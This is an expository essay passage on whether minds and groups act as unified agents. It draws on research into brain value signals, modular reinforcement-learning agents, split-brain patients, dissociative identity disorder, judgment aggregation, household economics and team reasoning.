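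Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021) that the brain may not compute economic value at all. A valuable reward also attracts attention and makes an animal act more vigorously, so a neuron that responds to attention or vigour will appear to respond to value. People can also choose without a common scale, as Tversky's participants did when they compared the prizes of two lotteries and ignored a small difference in the odds.

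Hayden and Niv propose that the brain often learns directly what to do, without estimating what each option is worth. A gambler who wins on the left lever could become more inclined to pull it again. The gambler would then know which lever to favour, but would have no number for comparing a pull with a phone call from a friend.

To decide between these accounts, researchers have to interfere with the supposed value signal and see whether choices change. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choices, but that damaging it or switching it off has had conflicting effects. Value signals also appear in several other regions, and interfering with those regions changes choices too. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, rats made the same economic choices with part of the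 orbitofrontal cortex switched off. A single region therefore seems unlikely to hold the common scale, though a network of regions might.

Settling whether the brain computes values on a common scale would not settle whether one utility function fits a person. A brain that learned only what to do could still make coherent choices, since coherence does not require computing a utility, and a brain with a common scale could make incoherent ones. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, argues that representing values precisely uses energy, and that people's inconsistency reflects the best trade-off between precision and energy use.

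The dispute matters more for choices between very different things. If the brain has no general scale of value, we have less reason to expect someone to trade money for friendship at the same rate in different settings.

### Why a divided brain might work better

Conflict between parts of a brain can be compatible with good design, even if evolution shaped the brain to keep one animal alive and reproducing. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) proved mathematically that when a decision-making system with a single purpose faces natural physiological limits, the best possible design can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another.

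An invented example makes this less surprising. An animal has to decide whether to approach a bush. One of its circuits detects only berries, and another detects only signs of a predator. Each circuit outputs one number, and the animal approaches if their sum is positive. The animal does best if the berry circuit's number is positive and proportional to the food, and the predator circuit's number is negative and proportional to the danger. With 6 units of food and 4 of danger, the signals are 6 and −4, so the animal approaches.

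Each circuit serves only one goal, and the circuits oppose each other whenever berries and a predator are both near. Yet the animal always makes the best choice, and one utility function, food minus danger, fits everything it does. The parts of a brain can therefore conflict while the whole behaves coherently. The conflict comes from the limits on each circuit, since a circuit that could detect and weigh everything would not need another to oppose it.

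Livnat and Pippenger's proof removes an evolutionary objection to divided brains, but it does not show that human brains are divided. In *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, the economists Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2011) also assume that the brain's resources are limited. They model the brain as an organisation whose coordinator divides these resources among systems that each have a task. Each system alone has information about how much it needs, and the systems compete for larger shares.

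Simulations suggest that having separate valuation systems can also help an agent learn. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built artificial agents with four bodily needs and an internal level for each. Each agent moved around a grid with four resources concentrated in different places. At every step, each level fell slightly and rose by the amount of the matching resource at the agent's new location. The agent could see its four levels and the nearby squares, and had to raise each level from 0.5 to 5 and keep it there.

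One type of agent had a single neural network, which learned from one reward that combined all four needs. The other type had four smaller networks, which each received the same information but a reward for only one need. For every possible move, each network estimated the future reward for its need, and the agent added up the four estimates and made the move with the highest total. Both types had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

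The single learner needed a long initial period of random moves to do well. The divided agent performed as well as the best single learners, or better, with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that this is because pursuing one need makes the agent explore on behalf of the others. While the agent is looking for water, its food network also learns about places that a search for food would not have led to.

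Halfway through training, they then fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The single learner got worse at controlling its other three needs and did not clearly recover, while the divided agent performed about as well as before.

The way they combined the needs probably explains part of this result. The single learner's reward was the reduction in

*D* = √(*d*₁⁴ + *d*₂⁴ + *d*₃⁴ + *d*₄⁴),

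where *d*ᵢ is the distance of each level from its target. If the other levels are on target, correcting an error of 1 reduces *D* by 1. Once one level is stuck 15 above its target, the same correction reduces *D* by only about 0.002, so the single learner has almost no incentive to look after its other needs. The divided agent's rewards don't shrink in this way. A single learner that received the plain sum of the four separate rewards would have avoided this particular problem, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of division itself.

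A longer study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), tested the two designs in various environments. The divided agents again explored without being programmed to, and they coped better with change and with a growing number of needs. The group suggests that the same advantages may explain why people have often described themselves as having several selves. The simulations make that idea plausible, but they compare two computer programs and provide no direct evidence about how the brain is built.

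The divided agent also needs something like a common currency. Dulberg and colleagues cite Hayden and Niv's doubts about one, but their agent adds the four estimates together, which makes sense only if a unit of "thirst" counts the same as a unit of "hunger". The agent still compares needs, but it does so when choosing an action instead of when calculating the reward.

An agent made of several valuation systems can even be equivalent to a single agent. In 2003 Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed that when parts' estimates are added up in this way, the whole agent learns to maximise the sum of their rewards if each part learns from what the whole agent actually does next. The whole agent does worse if each part values a move as if that part would make every later decision alone, as in the ordinary learning rule that Dulberg and colleagues used.

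### Whether the parts are agents

Writers who describe the mind as a group have meant very different things by its members, only some of which would count as agents by Dennett's test.

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described the mind as a collection of small, mindless processes that he called agents. When a child stacks blocks, an agent called Builder sets off other agents that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Builder competes with Wrecker, which knocks towers down. If their conflict goes on too long, the agent above them, Play, loses control to a rival such as Eat. Minsky wanted to explain intelligence by parts that have none, so most of his agents are too simple to count as subagents in Dennett's sense.

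Therapists have tended towards the other extreme. In Internal Family Systems, a psychotherapy Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s, clients talk to inner parts as if to people. Some parts carry painful memories, and others protect the client from them, for instance by avoiding reminders. Sotala tries to build a similar model without assuming little people in the head. He imagines a robot that has survived a disaster. Its designers might have it store what happened just before the disaster, and let a special process take control whenever something similar appears. That process would behave much like a protective part.

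Clients may find it useful to talk to their parts, but this is poor evidence that the parts are agents. A therapist who asks a part what it fears invites the client to describe the part as something that has fears.

In his 2018 essay *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Jan Kulveit finds Minsky's agents too simple and the therapists' parts too complex, since describing a human as a group of humans explains little. He looks for something in between, drawing on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to make some of its predictions come true. In his model, many subprograms each track one variable, which may be as simple as hunger or as complicated as social status. Each predicts a desirable state of its variable, and when the actual state differs, the error creates pressure to act.

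Kulveit thinks utility functions may describe these subprograms better than the whole person. People should look most coherent when one subprogram controls behaviour, as in a narrow task, or when several manage to bargain, and least coherent when very different subprograms are stuck in a conflict where none can do better by changing course alone. This fits his observation that people trade stocks for money fairly consistently, but exchange money, free time and friendship at very different rates in different situations. He gives no measurements to support this observation.

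In his model, beliefs and goals are also hard to tell apart. A person who strongly predicts failure may act in ways that bring it about, because failing makes the prediction correct. An observer could describe the prediction as a belief or as a goal, and expect the same behaviour either way.

Kulveit calls the model a best guess and says he has no formal training in cognitive neuroscience. A commenter on the essay accepted that people might consist of several agents but did not see how predictive processing supported this, since the theory implies that a system running on prediction errors acts like an agent. The case for several agents therefore has to come from other evidence.

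Many of the parts in this section fail Dennett's test because they have no beliefs or plans of their own. The blogger Scott Alexander described a robot that fires a laser at anything blue. It seems to want to rid the world of blue objects, but if someone projects a blue hologram in front of it, it fires at the hologram forever and ignores the projector. Similarly, if the kiosk moved across the street, the man's habit alone would take him to its old spot, whereas an agent that wanted a cheese roll would cross over.

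A drive such as hunger changes what a woman looks for, but she looks for it using abilities that aren't specific to hunger. If her usual restaurant is closed, she finds a new one with the same memory of the town and the same ability to plan that she would use to find a pharmacy. *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* makes the related point that an agent's ability to solve new problems belongs to the organisation of the whole system and not to its components.

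Dulberg and colleagues' networks come closer to being subagents. Each has its own reward and its own estimates of the future, and an observer who knew only that the water network favours water could predict which direction it would favour from most squares of the grid. But that prediction depends on the network having been trained in that grid. A network can also counter the other three only by favouring its own direction more strongly. It cannot foresee their next move and prevent it, as the woman with the alarm clock does in the evening.

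Feeling divided also doesn't settle whether a person is one agent. Plato argued that a thirsty man who refuses to drink must have more than one part, because the same thing cannot pull in opposite directions at once. IAI's *You are both one self and many selves* asks whether such conflicts show that a person is more than one agent. The example of the animal at the bush suggests that they don't. Its circuits pull in opposite directions, but an observer can predict everything it does by ascribing a single goal to it.

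Habits and drives are therefore usually better described as parts than as subagents. They favour different things, but most of what they need to act intelligently belongs to the person as a whole. This objection to calling them subagents would be much weaker if two parts of one brain stopped sharing information.

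## Split-brain patients and dissociative identity disorder

Surgeons have cut most of the connections between the two halves of the brain in a small number of patients, to stop seizures spreading from one side to the other. These patients had severe epilepsy that drugs did not control. The surgeons cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres, and in some patients smaller tracts nearby, but left deeper connections intact.

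Surprisingly, after the patients recovered, they behaved normally in company and reported feeling the same as before. According to *A little history goes a long way*, this made the neuroscientist Roger Sperry wonder what the corpus callosum was for. He cut it in cats and monkeys, which also seemed normal until he designed tests that sent information to one hemisphere at a time.

### The classic tests

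In the 1960s Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga tested people in a similar way. What a person sees to the left of the point she is looking at goes to her right hemisphere, and vice versa. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. If a patient stares at a dot while an experimenter flashes a picture to one side, too briefly for her eyes to move, the picture reaches only one hemisphere directly.

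*Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual result. Patients could name an object that appeared on the right. When it appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the same object with the left hand. A patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, but he did not know why. Touch produces the same pattern. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a patient who, with her eyes closed, cannot name a comb in her left hand but runs it through her hair when told to use it.

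Some patients did explain such actions, but wrongly. In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient called P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked him why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a process that makes up reasons for whatever the body does. P.S. did not seem to realise that he was guessing. A person's explanation of their actions is therefore weak evidence that those actions followed a single plan.

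P.S. also gave two answers about what job he wanted. He said he wanted to be a draughtsman, but when the experimenters directed the question to his right hemisphere, his left hand spelled "automobile race" in letter tiles. This looks more like two sets of goals than a habit that outlasts its reward. But it was one answer from one patient, whose right hemisphere understood an unusual amount of language, and people with intact brains also change their minds about careers.

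### Divided sight and shared responses

Pinto, Neville and colleagues, in *Split brain* (2017), tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely severed. Neither could compare something on the left with something on the right, so each hemisphere seemed to process its own half of the scene. But the patients could report that something had appeared, and where, on either side, with either hand or in words. This contradicts the textbook account, in which the side of the picture determines which hand can respond to it.

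De Haan and colleagues describe a more detailed comparison from this work, in which the patient was better at matching one picture to another when the picture appeared on the left, and better at matching a picture to a word when it appeared on the right. It made little difference whether the patient answered aloud, with the left hand or with the right. Similarly, when Sperry's group had earlier shown patients faces made of two different halves, the patients mostly chose a match for the left half, even if they pointed with the right hand.

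Pinto and his co-authors concluded that a split-brain patient is one conscious agent with divided perception. On this view, patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they couldn't identify what they saw.

Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) defended a different explanation, cross-cueing. If a light flashes on the left, the right hemisphere may move the eyes or slightly tense a facial muscle. The left hemisphere can detect that movement and use it to produce the correct answer. Cross-cueing works best when there are only a few possible answers, such as "left" or "right".

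De Haan's group, which included Pinto and Volz, added two other possibilities. Information may cross through the uncut connections deep in the brain, and each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side. The group agreed that the evidence could not determine whether these patients contain one conscious agent or two, because two agents could coordinate their answers and one agent could receive badly integrated information, like someone watching a film whose sound is out of sync with the picture.

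A later study of one patient, *Visual integration across fixation*, found that he was very poor at matching things across the midline but felt confident he was doing well. He could combine the two sides when the task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time. The study attributes this to a slow, conscious process that remains unified. But working in steps would also leave more time for cross-cueing.

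### One centimetre of fibres

In the newest study, *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025), Bekir, Hopf and colleagues tested four people who had the operation more recently. Three had complete cuts, and one, BT, had kept about a centimetre of fibres at the back. BT's surgeon had meant to cut all the fibres but stopped when continuing became dangerous.

In one test, the experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger, and the patient had to indicate the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other hand. In the other tests, patients had to name objects they were holding and count fingers that the experimenter held up to one side. The table gives the number of correct answers.

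| Test | BT (partial cut) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a touch on the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locating it on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Naming an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Counting fingers on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | No data |
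| Counting fingers on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | No data |

TJ insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, although she could accurately locate touches on it with the same hand. When she failed to copy a pattern of coloured blocks with her right hand, she said there was something wrong with her vision, an explanation much like P.S.'s. She then copied most of the patterns quickly with her left hand.

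Bekir and colleagues found no sign of the unified responses that Pinto's group reported. Their strongest evidence is the touch test, because it required no speech. The counting test is a poor check on Pinto's result, since patients could only answer aloud. Some tests also had very few trials, because the experimenters stopped when patients became frustrated.

The results may also differ because the patients were at different stages of recovery. Bekir's three patients with complete cuts were tested six months to three years after surgery. Pinto's two patients were tested decades after surgery, as Discover points out, so they had much longer to learn to compensate for the cut.

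The researchers expected the remaining fibres to carry visual information and little else, but BT showed no disconnection on any test. Using brain scans, Santander, Bekir and colleagues also found, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated in patients with partial cuts, and that only complete cuts disrupted this coordination on a large scale. The researchers suspect that BT's brain rerouted information through the remaining fibres in the six years after his operation. Some earlier patients with similar remnants still had trouble sharing information between the hemispheres when researchers tested them within six months of surgery. Nobody tested BT that early, so he may never have had this problem.

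Two hemispheres that receive the same sights and sounds may become active together without exchanging anything, so coordinated activity does not prove that they communicate. The same research programme reported to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society that some networks still looked connected after a complete cut, even in patients whose behaviour showed disconnection. BT's behaviour is therefore better evidence than his scans. It suggests that unity does not decline in proportion to the number of fibres cut, and that a small remaining connection can be enough for one brain to act as one agent.

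### How many minds

In 1971 the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that no whole number of minds fits these patients. He rejected the idea that the patient has one mind, in the left hemisphere, and that the right hemisphere is an automaton, because the right hemisphere can follow instructions and recognise objects by touch. He rejected two minds because outside the laboratory the patient behaves like one person, pursuing one set of purposes with his whole body. He also rejected the idea that a second mind appears only during experiments, because nothing happens inside the patient's head at the start of an experiment that could create one.

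The remaining answer is that the patient has a single mind containing the experiences of both hemispheres. Nagel rejected this too, because we expect someone who has two experiences at once to be able to compare them, and these patients often cannot. He concluded that the ordinary idea of a countable mind does not apply to these patients.

Nagel's argument depends on how completely the operation separates the hemispheres. If cross-cueing and deep connections explain the patients' everyday unity, each patient could still have two minds that cooperate. Theories of consciousness don't settle how many minds there are either. Integrated information theory implies two conscious agents, because far more information is combined within each hemisphere than between them. Under recurrent processing theory, one mind could have experiences that it cannot combine.

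The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient is one person but contains two thinkers, because each hemisphere supports its own beliefs and decisions. The two thinkers form one person because neither thinks of itself as distinct from the other, and each takes the whole patient to be "me". This fits an experiment in which each hemisphere could recognise the patient's own face. It also fits the rare cases in which one hand reaches for clothes that the patient does not want to wear. According to *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory*, such patients complain of a misbehaving limb and do not report a second personality. But speech usually comes from the left hemisphere, so these reports are poor evidence about how the right hemisphere represents itself.

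De Haan and colleagues propose a more direct test. An experimenter would ask the patient to choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining something, such as a particular movement. A scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent random choosers would agree about a quarter of the time, and ten times in a row only about once in a million attempts. Persistent disagreement would be good evidence for two decision-makers, but agreement would be harder to interpret, because two hemispheres that have shared a lifetime of experience may have the same favourites.

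Even clear evidence of two agents in these patients would not show that everyone else contains two. The philosopher Roland Puccetti argued in 1973 that it would, because cutting fibres could not create a second mind. But cutting a connection can turn one decision-maker into two. If a firm's two offices make every decision together over a shared network and someone cuts the cable, each office has to start deciding alone. The operation may divide a brain in the same way. BT's results support this comparison, because an ordinary brain has far more connecting fibres than BT seems to need.

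### Separate identities and shared memories

In dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, a person reports two or more distinct identities and repeated gaps in memory. Many patients say that one identity cannot remember what happened to another. If that were literally true, an identity would be a much better candidate for a subagent than a drive such as hunger, because it would have its own beliefs and could use the whole brain to plan.

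*Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory* (Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues, 2021) tested 12 patients who each chose two identities that reported no memory of each other's experiences. One identity heard one of two stories, about either an afternoon at home or a walk in a park. The patient then switched identities and heard the other story. After switching back to the first identity, she read a list of sentences and said which she recognised from either story.

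The researchers compared the patients with actors who had practised faking the disorder and with people who had heard one or both of the stories.

| Group | Recognised from the first story | Recognised from the second story |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 67% | 35% |
| Actors faking the disorder | 83% | 1% |
| People who heard only the first story | 86% | 2% |
| People who heard both stories | 84% | 88% |

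The patients hardly ever claimed to recognise sentences that came from neither story, so guessing does not explain the 35%. In a second experiment, each identity carried out tasks such as drawing shapes or folding paper. The result was similar: patients recognised 38% of what the other identity had done, and the actors recognised 3%.

Marsh and colleagues suggest that the amnesia may be more perceived than actual. Their results also count against simple faking. The actors denied recognising nearly everything, as someone pretending to have amnesia would, while the patients admitted recognising things they were not supposed to know. But the actors had only a week or two to prepare, and someone who had faked the disorder for years might respond differently.

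The results do not rule out a partial barrier. Patients recognised about half as much of the second story as of the first, and their generally poorer memory does not explain that gap. But a barrier that lets this much information through does not give each identity a separate set of beliefs.

Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally (2012), in *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, tested whether patients recognised more than they reported. Nine patients learned three target words, then pressed "yes" whenever one appeared and "no" for every other word. Some of the other words were details about an identity they said they couldn't remember, such as its favourite food. If the patients didn't recognise these details, they should have rejected them as quickly as irrelevant words. The patients took an average of 487 milliseconds to reject them, compared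 with 462 for irrelevant words and 491 for details about the identity taking the test.

This implies that the patients recognised the details at some level. It does not show whether they were sincere, because actors who tried to hide their recognition slowed down about as much. Huntjens and colleagues also point out a weakness in two earlier case studies that seemed to demonstrate real amnesia. In those studies, one identity did not report another's memories, but a person may have a memory without reporting it.

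However, identities that share a memory may still have different goals. The woman who sets her alarm in the evening remembers everything the next morning and still stays in bed. Two identities would count as separate agents only if each showed its own stable preferences whenever it returned, which is the same test that applies to a banker's "role self". These memory experiments did not test that. Changes of voice and posture are also weak evidence of separate agents, because the researcher who tested the participants did not know who was a patient and rated the actors' changes about the same as the patients'.

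### Trauma or a learned role

Researchers disagree about what causes the disorder. *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID* describes the trauma model, in which children who suffer severe abuse learn to cope by dissociating, or detaching themselves from what is happening. In one version, the abuse also prevents a child's personality from becoming integrated, which leaves separate parts with amnesia between them. Supporters of the sociocognitive model argue that people learn to present themselves as several identities, influenced by films, suggestive therapists and what others expect of them. This model doesn't imply that patients are lying, because a person can learn a role this way and sincerely believe in it.

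*Dissociation, trauma, and borderline personality disorder* cites many studies linking dissociation to childhood maltreatment, but describes the causes as still strongly debated. This link supports trauma as a cause, but is not evidence that the identities are separate agents. The memory experiments count against the version of the trauma model with strict amnesia between parts, but they do not rule out that abuse can make someone feel divided while her memory remains largely shared. The sociocognitive model explains that combination too, since a person who believes she is several people would expect to forget what the others did.

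The dispute therefore matters more for treatment than for deciding how many agents a patient is. On either account, she may experience her identities as completely separate even though much of what one learns is available to the others.

### One body and one action

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1989) offered a reason to expect unity even in a divided brain. A person has to act, and she has only one body. Korsgaard imagined two hemispheres that send contradictory orders to the limbs, so that neither achieves anything unless they agree. She concluded that a person is one agent for practical reasons, whatever the brain is like inside. When a person deliberates, she has to see herself as a single agent choosing among her conflicting desires.

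The need to share one body may push a split-brain patient's hemispheres to coordinate. A hand that acts against the patient's wishes is mainly a problem soon after surgery, and most patients go on to live ordinary lives. But a body can do more than one thing at a time, so sharing one doesn't always require agreement. In some experiments the two hemispheres searched a display independently, and when a patient's hand grabs the wrong shirt, it acts without any agreement between the hemispheres.

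Ismael (2014), in *On Being Someone*, distinguishes two kinds of coordinated system, self-organising and self-governing. In a self-organising system, such as a crowd, each member reacts to the others, and the result can look planned although nobody planned it. A self-governing system pools its information and weighs the claims of its parts to decide what is best for the whole. A split-brain patient is one agent in Ismael's sense if some process weighs what both hemispheres favour, but is closer to a self-organising system if the hemispheres coordinate only through small movements of the eyes and face. The patients' ordinary behaviour is compatible with either possibility.

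Dissociative identity disorder raises a different difficulty, because identities that take turns never have to agree on what to do at a given moment. Korsgaard answers that most things worth doing take time. For example, an identity that enrols on a course on Monday needs whoever is in control on Thursday to attend it. This gives the identities a reason to cooperate, but it does not guarantee that they will, just as the woman with the alarm clock has the same reason to get up at six but stays in bed.

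Korsgaard's argument also doesn't depend on the parties sharing a brain. Two people rowing one boat can steer only one course, and they will go round in circles until they agree on it. Unlike two hemispheres, they can get out, but while they are in the boat they have the same practical reason to act as one.

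## Agents made of more than one brain

Two people rowing a boat need to agree on only one thing at a time, but a committee or a firm has to answer many connected questions, often over years. If its answers contradict one another, an outsider can't predict what it will do by assuming it has one set of beliefs and goals. A group that can be predicted this way is a group agent, meaning a coherent agent whose members are themselves agents.

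### Three judges and two premises

A group that decides by majority vote can reach inconsistent judgments even when each member's judgments are consistent. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) illustrates this with an example of a three-judge court, borrowed from legal scholars. The law makes a defendant liable if and only if he had a valid contract and broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
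|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly. If the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from the results, it finds the defendant liable. If it votes only on the conclusion, it finds him not liable. If it votes on all three questions, it holds that he had a contract, that he broke it, and that he isn't liable, which contradicts the law. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its majority on every question or keep its views consistent, but it can't always do both.

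With a third premise, a group can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each accepts a different two of these premises, so all three oppose the purchase. But every premise has a majority of two to one, so if the group votes on each premise and follows the results, it buys the guard.

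A better voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no rule that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can turn every possible combination of consistent individual views into a set of group views that is complete, is consistent, and includes everything it implies.

The judges' votes are enough to prove this for a group of three. If a rule treats all members alike and all propositions alike, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. "He had a contract", "he broke it" and "he is not liable" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts the law. If it rejects them, it must accept that he is liable, which implies that he had a contract, and the court has rejected that.

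Real groups avoid the problem by giving up one of these requirements. A company may let its directors overrule the other members, a committee may vote only on premises, and a panel may decline to take a view on some questions. Majority voting also works if the members can be lined up from left to right so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of members, the group then adopts all the views of the person in the middle.

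Preferences raise a similar difficulty, which Kenneth Arrow analysed in 1951. Suppose the three rankings that the changeable person in Regenwetter's kind of model held on different mornings belong instead to three friends, one each. Two of the friends then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If they decide each swap by majority vote and never look ahead, a trader can run a money pump on the group, even though no member's own preferences are cyclic.

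The discursive dilemma also arises when a group answers its questions months apart. In List and Pettit's example, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to cut other spending. If the party also refuses to borrow, it must make the cuts to stay consistent with its earlier decisions, even if most members now vote against them. A group that pursues a purpose over time therefore needs views of its own, which can't be worked out by counting its members' opinions on each question.

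List and Pettit later went further. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes them as concluding that group agents are "unified rational agents over and above their individual members". The theorem does not establish that much. The employees' decision to buy the guard still follows from their nine votes on the premises and the rule for combining them, but an observer can't work out that decision from the three votes on the guard itself.

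### A couple's shopping

Economists have long treated a household as a single consumer, an assumption they can test. Suppose tea becomes slightly more expensive, and the household receives just enough extra money to afford what it bought before. It will probably buy a little more coffee. If the household maximises one utility function, the change in its coffee purchases per dollar added to the price of tea equals the change in its tea purchases per dollar added to the price of coffee, with the same kind of compensation. In general, if *S*ᵢⱼ is the compensated effect of the price of good *j* on purchases of good *i*, a single utility maximiser must have *S*ᵢⱼ = *S*ⱼᵢ for every pair of goods.

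The collective model of the household gives each partner a separate utility function. It assumes only that the outcome is efficient, so that no other affordable choice would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. Under standard assumptions, an efficient couple acts as if it maximises

*μu*_A + (1 − *μ*)*u*_B,

where *μ* is a number between 0 and 1 that represents partner A's influence. If *μ* never changes, this sum is itself a single utility function, and the couple fits the standard model of one agent. But *μ* might change with prices or with each partner's income.

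Suppose a couple divides $100 between her concert tickets and his books, and each partner's utility is the logarithm of the amount spent on their own item. The couple then spends $100 × *μ* on tickets, where *μ* is her share of influence over the decision. If both partners have equal influence, they spend $50 on tickets. If she gets a pay rise, he takes an equal pay cut, and *μ* rises to 0.6, they spend $60, whereas a single utility maximiser would not change its spending because total income and prices are the same.

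Changes in *μ* can also break the symmetry between price effects, but only in a limited way. Let *a*ᵢ be the extra amount of good *i* the couple buys as *μ* rises, and *b*ⱼ the change in *μ* when good *j* becomes dearer, again with compensation. For an efficient couple,

*S*ᵢⱼ − *S*ⱼᵢ = *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ − *a*ⱼ*b*ᵢ.

Two numbers per good must therefore account for every departure from symmetry. This weaker condition can fail only when there are at least five goods.

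Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested both conditions on Canadian surveys of household spending. Couples failed the symmetry test, but people living alone did not. The couples' spending was consistent with the weaker condition and depended on which partner received the income, as in the example of the tickets and books.

The single people are a useful control because a flaw in the statistical method would probably have made them fail the test too. But Browning and Chiappori combined data from many households, so their test relied on assumptions about how tastes vary between households. The result is better evidence about single people as a group than about any one person's consistency.

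Economists can avoid that problem by using Afriat's theorem to test each household on its own purchases. In 2007, Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Frederic Vermeulen worked out the conditions that a couple's purchases must meet. The man who bought mostly the more expensive fruit on both days contradicted himself, but a couple could consistently make the same purchases if the woman chose on Monday and the man chose on Tuesday. Showing that a couple is not efficient takes at least three purchases of at least three goods. In 2009 they tested Russian couples and rejected the single utility function, but could not reject the general collective model. That model succeeded partly because it is flexible, since any purchases that fit one utility function also fit two.

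Some households do not even use their resources efficiently. Christopher Udry found that households in rural Burkina Faso farmed women's plots less intensively than similar plots controlled by men. Moving some labour and fertiliser to the women's plots should have increased the household's total harvest. A single utility maximiser would not waste resources like this, and neither would a couple that bargains efficiently.

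An efficient couple can still be unfair, since *μ*, the weight on one partner's utility, might be 0.95. In the Philippines, Lawrence Haddad and Ravi Kanbur found that 30 to 40% of the inequality they measured between individuals was within households, where an economist who treats each household as one agent would miss it.

### "What should we do?"

In the collective model, two people with separate goals reach a compromise. Theories of team reasoning describe people who ask "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?"

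*What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes an example from the economist Michael Bacharach. You and another person must each click on A or B. If you both click on A, you each get £100. If you both click on B, you each get £1. If you choose differently, neither of you gets anything.

Clicking on A seems obviously right, but standard game theory doesn't explain why. A is your better choice if you think there is more than a 1 in 101 chance that the other person will choose it, but their choice depends on what they expect from you. If each of you is sure that the other will choose B, B is the best reply for both. This is true even if you both care only about the total. Two clicks on A produce £200 and two on B produce £2, but neither of you can raise the total by switching alone if you are both choosing B.

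Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden argued that people solve the problem by treating the pair as the agent. Each person works out which combination of actions would be best for the team, then does her part. Two clicks on A is clearly the best of the four combinations. *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* (Petersson, 2016) lists several other writers who blame such puzzles on the assumption that only individuals are agents.

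Team reasoning may also explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. *Team Reasoning* gives a version in which two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. A team that wants the highest total cooperates, because mutual cooperation yields 4 points, compared with 3 if one player defects and 2 if both do.

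But a generous individual would cooperate too. If she wants the highest total, she does better by cooperating whatever the other player does, because the total is 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if the other player defects. Cooperation in this game is therefore weak evidence of team reasoning. Bacharach's buttons avoid that problem, but clicking on A has a simpler explanation than team reasoning. A player who assumes the other person clicks at random expects £50 from A and 50p from B.

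Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose (2008) used games in which standard theory and team reasoning lead to different choices. Each game had only one equilibrium, a combination of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone, but another combination was better for the pair. Most players preferred the team-reasoning choice. This counts against standard theory, but some players may have chosen it based on a simple guess about what the other person would do.

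If a team is an agent, its goals might also differ from its members' goals. Sugden thought that a group might act on an objective that ranks pubs above wine bars even if every member prefers wine bars. A club founded to save village pubs might be an example. Experiments on team reasoning rarely test this possibility, because the team's goal is usually to maximise some combination of the players' own payoffs.

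Teams can also be short-lived. *What Is Team Reasoning?* quotes Sugden's definition, on which a team exists to the extent that its members take themselves to belong to it. Two strangers carrying a pram up a flight of steps could therefore be a team for half a minute. One brain might be part of several agents in a day, even if its owner's private preferences never change.

### A commitment to unity

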